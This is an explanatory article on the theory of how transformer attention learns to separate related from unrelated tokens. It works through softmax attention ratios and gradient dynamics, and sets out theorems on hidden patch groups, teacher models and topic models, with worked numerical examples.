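# How transformers learn which tokens are related: theorems on attention during training

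## What does it mean for attention to separate related from unrelated tokens?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or patches of an image. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and it now underlies nearly all large language models and many systems for images. The attention layer moves information between tokens by setting how much every other token contributes to each one. The network learns these proportions during training.

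Since about 2022, researchers have been trying to prove when training gets the proportions of attention right. In a typical proof, they train a very small transformer, often with a single attention layer, on artificial data with a known structure, and follow its parameters to see whether attention comes to favour the tokens that matter. But "favour" can mean quite different things, and so can "ratio", which appears in many of the theorems.

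### From scores to weights

A model is given the sentence "The dogs by the gate bark" with the last word hidden and has to fill the gap. It should predict "bark", which agrees with the subject "dogs", and not "barks", which would agree with the nearer noun "gate". The model receives six tokens: the five visible words and a placeholder for the hidden one. Two tokens are a related pair if their connection helps with the task. In this task, the placeholder and "dogs" are a related pair, while the placeholder is unrelated to "by" and "gate".

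Each token enters the layer as a vector, a list of numbers. One matrix of adjustable numbers turns the vector of token i into a query, qᵢ. Another turns the vector of token j into a key, kⱼ. The attention score of the pair is the dot product of the two, scaled by the square root of their length h:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √h

A function called softmax then converts the scores into attention weights:

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ)

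The weights wᵢⱼ are positive, and for each token i they sum to 1 over j. The value matrix turns each token j's vector into a value vⱼ, and token i receives the weighted sum Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ. An output layer makes a prediction from that sum.

Suppose the placeholder does not attend to itself, a common simplification. If all five words have a score of 0, each gets a weight of 20%. If "dogs" has a score of 2 and the others 0, the exponentials are about 7.4 for "dogs" and 1 for each other word, so "dogs" gets 7.4/11.4, or 65%, and the others get about 9% each. The size of the scores thus controls how selective the layer is. According to Cao's *Token Selection in the Self-Attention Mechanism*, scores near zero give a plain average, moderate scores give a weighted average, and very large ones give a "hard max", in which the top token gets all the weight.

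The names "score" and "weight" are not standard. *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (Jelassi, Sander and Li, 2022) calls the numbers after softmax the "score matrix", and *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) calls them "attention scores". The distinction matters because a score, computed before softmax, can grow without limit, while a weight, computed by softmax, cannot exceed 1.

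### What training has to do

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. If the right answer is "bark" and the model gives it a probability of 0.6, the usual cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. At a probability of 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. Theorists often use the squared distance between the prediction and the right answer instead. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) uses it because cross-entropy often approaches its minimum only as the model's weights grow to infinity, which makes the end point of training hard to write down.

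Gradient descent repeatedly computes how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly, then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In much of the theory, the parameters start at or near zero, so all scores are roughly equal at first and attention roughly averages over all the tokens.

Training does not always move attention away from that starting point. In one of Cao's examples, a walker moves around a ring of K positions, and a one-layer transformer has to predict the next position from the history. If the walker goes clockwise with some probability strictly between 0 and 1, and otherwise counter-clockwise, training concentrates attention on the latest position, the only one that matters. Training can fail if the walker always goes clockwise, even though that task looks easier. When the history covers a whole number of laps, every position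 occurs equally often, so the plain average carries no information about where the walker is. If training starts from zero, the attention weights stay exactly equal however long it runs, and the model is right one time in K. A random start helps to some extent.

### Learned and fixed features

When training changes the attention weights, it also changes the information that later layers receive. Theorists call this feature learning, meaning that training changes the network's internal representation. Without feature learning, the representation stays fixed and the network learns only how to combine its parts. In a transformer with frozen attention, for example, the attention layer gives the output layer the same averages throughout training.

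Han and Ghoshdastidar give a case where fixed attention fails. Their network reads strings over an alphabet of d symbols and must report whether one particular symbol occurs, without knowing in advance which symbol it is. They prove that for any attention pattern fixed beforehand, there is some target symbol for which no output layer can bring the loss below a certain constant. Fixed attention can succeed with d heads, which are attention patterns running in parallel, because each head can be devoted to one symbol and the output layer can pick the right one. With fewer than some constant times √d heads, fixed attention still fails, at least when the size of the output weights is limited. The proof requires this limit, which may or may not be removable.

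Experiments with 50 symbols fit the theorem. Training only the output layer, with random, frozen attention, gave 86% accuracy on test strings, while training both layers gave 100%. Fixed features can therefore work if the network has one for every possibility, but a single head is enough if training can adjust it.

But good performance does not prove that attention has learned the relation. On data built from topics, Li and colleagues fixed attention at a plain average and trained only the value matrix, and the loss was only slightly higher than when they trained everything. For images whose patches fall into hidden groups, Jelassi and colleagues prove that there is a transformer that classifies the images correctly even though its attention misses the groups entirely. A theorem about separation therefore has to show which solution training finds, not just that a good one exists.

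### Data with a known answer

That requires knowing which pairs are related, and nobody has a complete list for ordinary text. Theorists therefore use planted data models, which are artificial data distributions with the relevant relation built in. A planted version of the example sentence might contain 999 random filler words and one singular or plural noun at a random position, and the model would have to predict the verb form. The noun is related to the placeholder by construction, so theorists can prove whether attention finds it.

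The planted structure varies between papers. Li and colleagues use a topic model, in which each word belongs to one topic, so that they have a "ground truth". Han and Ghoshdastidar plant a single symbol. In the tasks that Cao analyses, the planted structure is a nearest neighbour, a relevant group of variables, or the previous step of a random walk. In *Scan and Snap*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) divide context words into distinct tokens, which occur with only one next word, and common tokens such as "the", which occur with many. Across this literature, then, "related" means whatever the data model makes useful. The models are also simple. The symbols in Han and Ghoshdastidar's strings are independent of one another, and Tian and colleagues assume very long sequences with no information about word order.

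Theorems also differ in how much training data they assume. Many concern the population loss, the average loss over the whole distribution, as if the network had infinitely many examples. This makes the algebra far easier. In Han and Ghoshdastidar's problem, all the symbols other than the target are interchangeable under the full distribution, so if their parameters start equal they stay equal, and four numbers are enough to describe all 2d parameters. A finite sample breaks the symmetry, since some irrelevant symbol will appear more often in the positive strings by chance. The proof then has to show that these chance differences are smaller than the true signal. Han and Ghoshdastidar's proof uses on the order of d ln d samples to get attention onto the right symbol, plus a fresh batch of order (ln d)/ε to train the output layer to a loss of ε.

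Jelassi and colleagues treat both situations and call them "idealized" and "realistic". The results Cao presents for training on planted data use the population loss. They do not cover memorising noise, because a network trained on the whole distribution has no accidental noise to memorise.

### The attention ratio and the share of attention

Fix one query, such as the placeholder, and compare a related token with an unrelated one. The attention ratio R is the weight of the related token divided by the weight of the unrelated one. Both weights have the same denominator, which cancels, and what remains is

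R = exp(score of the related token) / exp(score of the unrelated token) = exp(score gap)

where the score gap is the difference between the two scores. In the example the gap was 2 and R was 7.4. The ratio does not depend on how many other tokens there are. The amount of attention that reaches the related token very much does.

Suppose that k of the n tokens are related to the query, all with the same score, and that the other n − k share a lower score. Divide every exponential by that of an unrelated token. Each unrelated token then counts 1 and each related token counts R, so the related tokens together receive the share

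kR / (kR + n − k)

The proof in Han and Ghoshdastidar relies on the same expression, written for the attention that goes astray. Turned around, the formula gives the ratio needed for a share p: R = p/(1 − p) × (n − k)/k. For an input of 1,000 tokens it gives these values:

| Attention ratio R | Score gap | Share with 1 related token | Share with 10 related tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 1% |
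| 10 | 2.3 | 1% | 9% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 9% | 50% |
| 999 | 6.9 | 50% | 91% |
| 8,991 | 9.1 | 90% | 98.9% |
| 98,901 | 11.5 | 99% | 99.9% |

When one token among 1,000 is related and has ten times the weight of each unrelated token, it receives only about 1% of the attention. It needs 999 times the weight to receive half the attention and 8,991 times to receive 90%, although a 90% share requires a score gap of only 9.1. Increasing the gap from 0 to 4.6 raises the related token's share from 0.1% to 9%, and increasing it by another 4.5 raises the share to 90%. A plot of attention weights can therefore look almost flat for much of a training run in which the scores steadily move apart.

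Real scores vary within each group. Using the gap between the lowest-scoring related token and the highest-scoring unrelated one in the formula then gives a lower bound on the related tokens' share of attention. A word's total share also depends on how often it occurs. "The" occurs twice in the example sentence, so under equal scores it receives 40% of the attention and "dogs" receives 20%. Tian and colleagues account for this by multiplying the exponential of a word's score by the word's frequency, so a frequent word can have a large total share even with a modest score.

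### How much separation is enough

The weakest result a theorem can give is correct ordering, meaning that related tokens score higher than unrelated ones, so R is above 1. Jelassi and colleagues state their result about attention in this form. For each image patch, the highest scores belong to the members of its hidden group, so the groups can be identified from the scores. But a ratio of 1.01 also counts as correct ordering, and with one related token among 1,000, it raises that token's share of attention only from 0.1% to 0.101%.

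A stronger claim is that the related tokens receive a fixed share of the attention, such as half, however long the input is. By the formula, this requires an R of order n/k, or a score gap of about ln(n/k). Han and Ghoshdastidar's task requires a large share because, in their solution, the model's output is twice the share on the target symbol, minus 1. A string without the symbol gets exactly −1, which is correct, but a string with the symbol gets close to the correct +1 only if the symbol receives nearly all the attention. They prove that a score gap of ln(4d/ε²) reduces the loss to at most ε. For d = 50 symbols and a loss of 0.1, that is a gap of 9.9 and a ratio R of 20,000, for strings that average 49 symbols in length. This gap is sufficient but may well be larger than necessary.

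Not every task needs R to be so large, because the rest of the network can make up for diluted attention. Suppose the 999 unrelated tokens contribute independent noise that averages to zero, and that each contribution is typically as large as the related token's before weighting. The typical size of their sum grows only as the square root of their number, so the related token begins to stand out once R passes about √999, or 32, when it still receives only about 3% of the attention. The value matrix and output layer can then amplify the result. The required R therefore depends on the whole model and its data, so no universal threshold exists.

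The strongest claim is saturation, in which R grows without bound and attention approaches the hard max. Cao reports two results of this type. When one of D groups of variables determines the label, and each group forms one token, the relevant group's share of attention reaches at least 1 − exp(−Θ(D)), where Θ(D) grows in proportion to D. In the random walk, the latest position's share reaches at least 1 − exp(−Ω(N)) for a sequence of length N, where Ω(N) grows at least in proportion to N. By the share formula, the first result requires a score gap that grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while a fixed share requires only one that grows with the logarithm of that number. In the nearest-neighbour task, the loss reaches zero only if softmax puts all its weight on a single token, which is impossible at any finite R, but gradient descent still drives the loss towards zero.

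These claims are easy to confuse because "the transformer learns to attend to the relevant tokens" could describe any of them. A proof that attention ranks related tokens above unrelated ones does not show that the related tokens receive a useful share of the attention, and a 90% share on inputs of one length does not guarantee anything close to saturation.

### Which ratio a theorem is about

Many of these theorems contain a condition that some ratio exceeds a threshold, but that ratio is often not R.

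Sometimes separation refers to attention itself, and then it describes an outcome. For example, Li and colleagues prove bounds on how much more attention words on the same topic should receive than words on different topics to minimize the loss.

In other results, the ratio is a property of the training data that affects what the network learns. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies a copying task in which a trigger token appears twice at varying distances. Its ratio is high when a few short distances dominate the data. If the ratio is low enough, the network learns to find the earlier trigger by its content. If it is too high, the network learns a rule based on position, which fails when the layout changes. Signal-to-noise conditions, which compare the informative part of an input with its noise, also describe the data. Such conditions can determine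 which pattern forms without giving the size of R.

Proofs use ratios of growth rates as intermediate tools. Tian and colleagues define the "relative gain" of one distinct token over another as the ratio of their squared frequency-weighted attention, minus 1. They show that this gain equals its starting value multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with the leading token's score. A lemma in *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (2024) shows that, during one phase of training, the score between two target words rises at a rate of the same order as the rate at which a target word's score with a common token falls.

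Comparing how fast the scores grow proves, with little further argument, that attention orders them correctly. If two scores start equal and the related one gains more at every step, it stays ahead, which is how Jelassi and colleagues obtain their result. Proving anything stronger takes a further calculation, because the final gap depends on how much faster the related score grows and for how long.

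## Why does gradient descent raise the scores of related pairs?

A proof that compares how fast scores grow needs a formula for their growth. A short formula holds for any softmax attention layer on any data.

### The gradient of a score

Fix one query and drop its index. The layer's output for that query is o = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, and the loss L depends on o. Suppose for a moment that the weight of token j could increase a little while all other weights stayed put. The rate at which the loss would then fall is the token's usefulness, uⱼ. By the chain rule,

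uⱼ = −∂L/∂wⱼ = −(∂L/∂o) · vⱼ

A token is useful if its value vector points in a direction the output should move. In "The dogs by the gate bark", "dogs" is useful to the placeholder once its value vector pushes the output towards "bark". If the value vector of "gate" pushes the output towards "barks", then "gate" has negative usefulness.

In fact no weight can increase alone, because the weights sum to 1. Raising the score sⱼ increases wⱼ at the rate wⱼ(1 − wⱼ) and reduces each other weight wᵣ at the rate wᵣwⱼ. Adding up the effects on the loss gives

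−∂L/∂sⱼ = wⱼ(1 − wⱼ)uⱼ − Σᵣ≠ⱼ wᵣwⱼuᵣ = wⱼ(uⱼ − ū)

where ū = Σᵣ wᵣuᵣ is the attention-weighted average usefulness. Gradient descent changes each score by this amount times the step size. A score therefore rises only if its token is more useful than the average, and a token of some use still loses ground when the rest of the attention goes to better ones.

If four tokens have usefulness 1, 0, 0 and 0 and their scores start equal, each has an attention weight of 0.25 and the average usefulness is 0.25. With a step size of 1, the first step raises the useful token's score by 0.25 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.1875 and lowers each of the other scores by 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so the score gap is 0.25. The attention ratio R is then exp(0.25) ≈ 1.28, and the weights are about 0.30 for the useful token and 0.23 for each of the others. The second step raises the useful token's score by 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 and lowers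 each of the other scores by 0.23 × 0.30 ≈ 0.07.

| After step | Score of the useful token | Score of each other token | Score gap | Attention ratio R | Share of the useful token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.25 | 1.28 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.40 | −0.13 | 0.53 | 1.70 | 36% |

The second step adds slightly more to the gap than the first (0.28 against 0.25), because the factor wⱼ has grown. On long inputs, this feedback makes training slow at first and much faster later. If one of n tokens is useful, the first step opens a gap of only 1/n. If the usefulness stays fixed and n is 1,000, the useful token needs about 900 steps to reach 1% of the attention, and then only about 110 more to reach half.

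A token's usefulness, uⱼ, depends on the value vectors, which change during training, and it differs from one input to the next. If the value matrix is zero, every uⱼ is zero and no score changes. A theorem about related pairs therefore has to show that related tokens are more useful than average, over the whole data distribution and throughout training. In a full transformer, the scores also come from shared query and key matrices, so a step that raises one score usually changes many others. The theorems that follow avoid this by using attention that depends only on position.

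### Hidden groups of patches

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Unlike a convolutional network, which is built to combine neighbouring pixels, it starts with no information about which patches are neighbours. It has only a positional encoding for each patch, a vector of adjustable numbers that marks the patch's place. Yet after the model trains on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, nearby patches have similar encodings. Jelassi and colleagues wanted to explain how training on labels alone can produce this similarity.

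Each artificial image has D patches, divided into L hidden groups of C patches. The groups are the same in every image, and patches in a group need not be next to each other. Each image has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and one randomly chosen signal group. Every patch in the signal group contains the feature, a fixed vector w\*, multiplied by y. In the other groups, each patch independently contains +w\* with probability q/2, −w\* with probability q/2, and otherwise no feature. All patches also contain random noise perpendicular to w\*. The signal group represents something like a dog's nose, and the stray features in the other groups represent a distracting background.

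Adding up the features across the whole image is unreliable because the stray features outnumber the informative ones. Suppose the signal group has 4 patches and 25 patches elsewhere contain stray features with random signs. The signal group adds 4 to the total in the right direction, but the stray features outweigh it about 21% of the time. Jelassi and colleagues prove a general version of this for generalised linear models, which apply fixed weights to each patch, add up the results and pass the total through a single function. On their data, every such model mislabels an image with probability at least 1/8. Their transformer is also a generalised linear model while its attention is a plain average, so it cannot succeed unless its attention changes.

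Reading the patches group by group solves the problem. In the network analysed, each patch gathers a weighted total of the features it attends to. The network raises that total to an odd power p of at least 3, adds a small linear term, and sums the results over all patches. Suppose p is 3 and each patch attends only to its own group, and ignore the linear term. Each of the four patches in the signal group then gathers a total of 4, so together they contribute 4 × 4³ = 256. A stray feature that is alone in its group gives each of the four patches there a total of only 1, so it contributes 4 × 1³ = 4. Even if 25 stray features all have the wrong sign, they contribute at most 100.

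### From thousands of scores to two

Jelassi and colleagues use positional attention, in which the scores depend only on the patches' positions. Every image therefore gets the same attention weights, and only the values depend on its content. They also treat the scores as the trainable parameters and replace the value matrix with a single vector v. Each patch's score for itself stays fixed at a positive number, and when training on the population loss, they start all other scores at 0.

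That still leaves D(D − 1) scores, or 38,220 for an image of 196 patches. But swapping any two groups, or any two patches within a group, leaves the data distribution unchanged. Pairs of the same kind that start with equal scores therefore have equal gradients, and their scores stay equal. The trainable scores take only two values at each step, γ for pairs in the same group and ρ for pairs in different groups. The vector v also stays a multiple of w\*, because the noise averages to zero, so γ, ρ and the multiple α describe the whole network.

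The gradient formula shows why γ should grow faster. In this network, the usefulness of patch j to query patch i is a product of several factors. It is larger when the current prediction is worse, grows with the (p − 1)th power of the total that patch i already gathers, and is positive if patch j contains the feature with the right sign. Suppose i is in the signal group. If j is also in the group, it always has the right sign. Otherwise it has the wrong sign as often as the right one, so its usefulness averages out near zero. Attending to the signal group would also help a patch outside it, but the total such a patch gathers is usually small, and raising that total to the power p − 1 makes the patch's gradient smaller still.

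The fixed self-score matters here because it gives signal patches a larger total at the start. If it were also 0, every patch would gather the same plain average, and nothing would favor a query's own group. The gradient of the population loss with respect to every score would then be exactly zero, much as in Cao's example of the walker who always goes clockwise around the ring.

Jelassi and colleagues turn this into a comparison of growth rates. Write η for the step size, Γ for the attention weight of another patch in the same group, and G for D times the total share that a patch gives its own group, itself included. Up to factors that are logarithmic in the size of the problem, one step of gradient descent

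- raises γ by η αᵖ Γ Gᵖ⁻¹
- changes ρ by at most η αᵖ (1 + Γ Gᵖ⁻¹)/D.

At the start Γ is about 1/D, so the first rate is about ηαᵖGᵖ⁻¹/D and the second is about ηαᵖ/D. With p = 3 and G = 10, the same-group score grows about 100 times as fast, before the logarithmic factors. The self-score also helps by making G large enough to outweigh those factors when D is large. The general derivative printed in the appendix omits the pair's attention weight, but the calculations that use the derivative include it.

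### Three stages of training

The growth rates contain αᵖ, so the scores hardly move while α is small. The proof accordingly follows training through three stages.

At first only v changes. The signal patches push it towards w\*, while the stray features cancel on average because their signs are random. This stage ends when α reaches a threshold. By then the network has learned the feature but still weights the patches almost equally. It is close to a generalised linear model and makes the errors that such a model cannot avoid.

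In the second stage, the attention scores have to change. If they didn't, the stray features would keep outweighing the signal, and no value of α could bring the loss near zero. The same-group score γ now rises, while ρ stays bounded by a constant. The stage ends when the signal group's contribution to the gradient of α exceeds anything the other groups can contribute during the rest of training.

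After that, α can grow again while amplifying the stray features less than the signal, and it grows until the loss is close to zero.

The first of two theorems by Jelassi and colleagues is for training on the population loss, with v initially pointing along w\*. After enough steps, the C highest scores of every patch belong to the members of its own group, and the network classifies a new image correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the problem grows. This starting point is unrealistic, since the network is supposed to find w\*.

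The second theorem reaches the same conclusions without that help. Here v and the scores start at tiny random values, and training uses a finite sample. The gradient of a high power is almost zero near zero, so the proof adds an opening phase in which the small linear term in the network starts to change v. It then compares the real run with an intermediate one that takes the multiple α from the real run but trains the scores on the population loss. The scores of the two runs stay extremely close if the sample is large enough. The theorem requires a number of images polynomial in d, the length of a patch vector, but does not give the power, so it rules out an exponential requirement without giving a usable sample size.

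### Correct order at a small ratio

Jelassi and colleagues call this correct ordering "patch association". It holds from the first step on, although at that step the attention ratio is barely above 1 and the network still classifies badly.

The proof shows that the ratio stays small throughout training. It bounds exp(γ) by a quantity of order D^0.01, while ρ stays bounded by a constant. For 196 patches, D^0.01 is 1.05, and for a million patches it is 1.15. Unspecified constants multiply these figures, so they don't predict the ratio in a particular network. But the bound implies that as D grows, the share of attention a patch gives its own group shrinks towards zero, and nearly all its attention goes to unrelated patches.

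The network can still classify correctly because it multiplies each gathered total by D and then raises the result to the power p, which turns a modest difference between the totals into a large difference in the output. The theorem therefore explains why gradient descent pushes attention in the right direction, but not why some trained transformers have sharp attention maps.

### Good accuracy without the groups

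A transformer can also classify these images correctly without learning patch association. If the scores can take any values, the groups can be paired so that the patches in each group attend to the partner group. The network still processes every group as a unit, and because it adds the results over all patches, it doesn't matter which patches attend to a given group. The theorems show that gradient descent, from this particular starting point, reaches the solution in which patches attend to their own group.

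Gradient descent may not raise the scores of related pairs on other data. In one of the paper's experiments, every patch was independent Gaussian noise. The label was the sign of a small convolutional network that combined the patches within each group, so it still depended on the groups. A one-layer vision transformer reached a low test error, but its positional encodings did not reflect the groups.

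The two kinds of data differ in how patches vary together. In the planted images, all patches in the signal group contain the same feature, so it helps for one of them to attend to the others. In the Gaussian images, one patch gives no information about any other. It seems that attention needs more than labels that depend on a relation to learn that relation, which must also appear in the inputs or in a more detailed training signal. Jelassi and colleagues leave open which distributions lead to patch association.

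### Tests on real images

The researchers tested photographs using CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They divided each image into squares, with sides ranging from 2 to 32 pixels, and shuffled the squares the same way in every image. Two standard convolutional networks did badly when the squares were small, because shuffling destroyed the local patterns they depend on. A vision transformer with patches of 2 × 2 pixels was as accurate on the shuffled images as on the originals. The similarities between its positional encodings looked scattered, but when the researchers reversed the shuffle, compact neighbourhoods appeared.

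The unchanged accuracy is less surprising if the squares are the same size as the patches, because training on shuffled images is then the same as training on the originals with the positions renamed. Renaming them makes no difference to a network that learns its positional encodings from scratch. The recovered neighbourhoods are more informative because they confirm that the transformer groups patches by how they behave in the data, as in the theorem, although this network had seven layers and ordinary attention, which the theorem does not cover.

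On ImageNet, a small vision transformer with positional attention, which ignores content, reached 68.9% accuracy, against 71.9% for the same design with standard attention. Results on three smaller image datasets were also close. Ignoring content would reduce accuracy much more on text. In the planted task with one noun at a random position among 999 filler words, positional attention gives a position the same weight whether it holds the noun or a filler, so it cannot find the noun.

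Jelassi and colleagues also prove that a network can reuse the learned groups on new data in which the feature has changed.

### Learning from a teacher

The hidden groups are one planted structure among many. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, extend positional attention to a whole family of them. They train a one-layer transformer to imitate a fixed "teacher" of the form

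f\*(X) = σ(V\* X S\*)

The columns of X are the D input tokens. S\* is a table of attention weights in which each output position gives weight 1/K to K related positions and 0 to the rest. V\* is the teacher's value matrix, and σ is either the identity or one of two common activation functions.

Several familiar models fit this form. In a convolutional layer with average pooling, the related positions are the patches that the layer pools together. In a graph convolution, they are a node and its neighbours, if all nodes have the same number of neighbours. The tasks of averaging a few fixed tokens and predicting from a single relevant group of variables also fit. Cao's survey covers the classification version of the second task.

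The student's attention weights depend only on position vectors, which are at right angles to one another, so a gradient step changes each score separately, as in the four-token example. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version in which both content and position could affect the scores. Almost all the change was in the part of the matrix that compares positions, which supports ignoring content for these teachers, whose related tokens are always in the same positions.

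The inputs are independent Gaussian vectors, the kind of data on which Jelassi and colleagues' transformer failed to find the groups. Here gradient descent finds the related positions, probably because the teacher provides a separate answer for each output position, whereas a single label for a whole image gives little information about which patches belong together. Also, unless V\* is zero, only a student with the teacher's attention weights can match the teacher on every input.

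#### Why the loss falls as 1/T

All parameters start at zero, so the first step changes only the value matrix. From then on the same kind of symmetry keeps the problem small. The student's value matrix is always a multiple c of V\*, all related pairs have one score, and all unrelated pairs have another. Let a be the share of attention that goes to the K related positions. Without an activation function, the loss above the unavoidable noise is proportional to

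((D − K)/K) × (1 − ca)² + c²(1 − a)²

The first term measures how far the related tokens' contribution is from its correct size, and the second measures how much unrelated tokens contribute. A larger value matrix can make up for too little attention on the related tokens in the first term, but it increases the second. With D = 20 and K = 4, uniform attention puts a share a = 0.2 on the related positions, and the best c is 1. At a = 0.5, the best c is 1.6, and the loss is a quarter of its value under uniform attention. At a = 0.9, the best c is 1.1, and the loss is about 0.4% of that value. The loss is zero only when c = 1 and a = 1, and softmax can only approach a = 1 as the score gap goes to infinity.

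Late in training, the leakage 1 − a is proportional to 1/R, so the loss is proportional to 1/R². The slope that widens the score gap shrinks at the same rate, so the gap grows only as half the natural logarithm of the number of steps T. R therefore grows as √T, and the loss falls as 1/T. Training for ten times as many steps adds about 1.15 to the gap, multiplies R by about 3.2 and divides the loss by 10.

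This is much stronger than correct ordering, since attention converges to the teacher's weights. Zhang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so the training process itself is slow and a better proof could not give a faster rate. Wang and colleagues had proved an upper bound of order (log T)/T in 2024 for a related task, in which each input specifies the positions to select.

Longer inputs require many more training steps. At a given step size η, the loss after T steps is of order KD⁴/(ηT), so doubling the length of the input multiplies the number of steps needed for the same loss by 16. The theorem also requires a smaller step size for longer inputs. At the largest step size it allows, doubling the length multiplies the number of steps by about 90. Part of this increase comes from summing errors over all D positions in the loss, and part from scaling the scores by 1/√D.

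A second theorem covers inputs that are not Gaussian. For any new distribution whose inputs and answers have bounded average squared size, the student's loss eventually exceeds the teacher's by at most any chosen ε > 0. The number of training steps needed grows as 1/ε², so the excess falls only as 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. The guarantee is only relative to the teacher, so a student that copies the teacher closely also copies its errors. The theorem also assumes that the new inputs have the same number of positions as the training inputs.

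#### Synthetic data and handwritten digits

In simulations with 20 or 36 tokens, Zhang and colleagues found that the loss on Gaussian inputs fell as 1/T and the excess loss on inputs from an exponential distribution fell roughly as 1/√T, as predicted. The attention weights of related positions came close to 1/4 when the teacher averaged four tokens and 1/3 when it averaged three.

They then turned to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, whose inputs are far from Gaussian. They cut each image into 81 patches and trained a small convolutional network that pooled the patches in blocks of nine. Its test accuracy was only about 71%, but it just had to supply a first layer for the transformer to imitate. The transformer's value matrix aligned closely with the teacher's (their cosine similarity was above 0.9, where 1 means the same direction). Its attention also reproduced the blocks of nine,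 except for some patches at the edge of the image.

Those patches are almost always blank. A blank patch is a vector of zeros, so it passes on the same zeros in any position, and nothing in the training data distinguishes one block's blank patches from another's. The teacher's pooling rule makes them related, but attending to the right ones does not lower the loss on these images, so the loss provides no gradient signal to raise their scores.

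## How much more attention do words on the same topic receive?

In text, related tokens rarely appear in the same positions, so attention has to depend on which words the tokens are. Li and colleagues study this case with a transformer that ignores word order. Their theorem bounds the ratio of attention on same-topic words to attention on different-topic words.

### Documents made of topics

The planted structure is a topic model. The vocabulary consists of T topics with v words each, and no word belongs to two topics. (Here T is not the number of training steps, and v is not a value vector.) Each document has τ topics, chosen at random. Each word in the document comes from a random one of these topics and is equally likely to be any of that topic's v words. In a document that mixes music and algebra, "sonata" is related to "violin" but not to "polynomial". The proofs assume infinitely long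 documents, in which each of the τv possible words makes up exactly 1/(τv) of the text.

The network learns by predicting masked words, as did BERT, an influential early language model. Each position has probability p_m = 0.15 of being selected, and the network predicts the original word at the selected positions. The input at a selected position is the correct word with probability p_c = 0.1, a random word from the whole vocabulary with probability p_r = 0.1, and otherwise a mask token, which carries no information about the missing word.

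Each word enters the attention layer as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that word's slot and 0 everywhere else. The value matrix is then a table whose entry for words i and l sets how strongly word l, when attended to, supports predicting word i.

### The value matrix first, then attention

Li and colleagues trained all the matrices together on synthetic documents, starting from random values near zero. For about 400 steps the value matrix grew while the key and query matrices stayed close to zero, so attention remained almost uniform. Over the next 600 steps the key and query matrices grew, and the size of the value matrix levelled off.

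The gradients suggest why the value matrix learns before the query and key matrices. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so the gradient of the query matrix contains the key matrix as a factor, and vice versa, and both matrices are tiny at first. The gradient of the value matrix instead contains the attention weights, which sum to 1 from the start. *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* establishes a similar order for another task, with the output layer learning before attention.

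A four-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia also went through roughly these two stages in its first 400 steps. But the stages depend on the initial values and the learning rate, and usually aren't visible with common default settings. In the theory, the stages are completely separate. The first optimizes the value matrix under uniform attention, and the second freezes that matrix and optimizes the attention weights.

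Under uniform attention, every position gathers the same summary, the frequency of each word in the document. The best prediction spreads its probability evenly over all the words of the document's topics. Many value matrices achieve this, because only totals matter: the total support for a word from its own topic must exceed the total from any other topic by about 1.16. (The figure is above 1 because only 86.5% of positions still show their original word, and 1/0.865 is 1.16.)

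A slight penalty on the squares of the matrix entries singles out one solution, because the penalty is smallest when the total is spread evenly. The value matrix then consists of uniform blocks, in which each word contributes equally to all v words of its own topic and has almost no effect on the rest.

### Bounds on the ratio

With this value matrix frozen, Li and colleagues assume that a token showing a word gives only three different attention weights. One is the weight of a token on a different topic. Dividing the other two by it gives

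- α, for a different word on the same topic
- β, for another copy of the same word.

Both are attention ratios. The uniform blocks treat all the words of a topic alike, so the loss depends only on the average ratio over the topic's v words:

γ = ((v − 1)/v) α + (1/v) β

The theorem states that the γ with the lowest loss satisfies

λ₁(τ − 1) < γ < λ₂T

where

λ₁ = (a + p_m p_r)(2 − a)/(2a)

λ₂ = 100 (a/(p_m p_r) + 1)

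and a = 1 − (1 − p_c)p_m is the fraction of positions that training leaves unchanged. For masking rates of 0.15, 0.1 and 0.1, a is 0.865, λ₁ is about 0.58 and λ₂ is about 5,900.

The lower bound rises with the number of topics in the document, from 2.3 for 5 topics to 58 for 101. Ignoring masked and random tokens, a word's own topic makes up 1/τ of the document, and by the share formula it receives γ/(γ + τ − 1) of the attention. At the lower bound, this share is λ₁/(1 + λ₁), or about 37%, however many topics the document has. Uniform attention would give the topic 20% in a document with 5 topics and 1% in one with 101.

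So the theorem guarantees the topic a fixed share of attention, which is much stronger than correct ordering. But it does not guarantee that share to other words on the topic, because all the extra attention could go to repetitions of the word itself. If a topic has ten words, for example, α = 0 and β = 100 give the same γ, and therefore the same loss, as α = β = 10.

### Why the bounds involve τ and T

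A mask token has no topic, so α and β do not affect where it attends. They matter only at the 20% of selected positions where the input is a word instead of a mask token. That word is equally likely to be the original or a random replacement.

If the word is right, attending to its topic narrows the prediction from τv words to v. Words on the other τ − 1 topics also receive attention, so γ has to grow with τ. If the word is a random replacement, its topic is probably absent from the document, and attending to that topic would make the model favor the wrong words. In that case, however, the only tokens on the topic are other random replacements, which are so rare that they receive little attention unless γ is of order T.

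Suppose there are 1,000 topics, the document has 10 of them, and the ratio γ is 65. Leaving mask tokens aside, a genuine word gives its own topic about 88% of its attention. With the same γ, a random word from an absent topic gives its own topic about 0.1% and spreads the rest almost evenly over the document.

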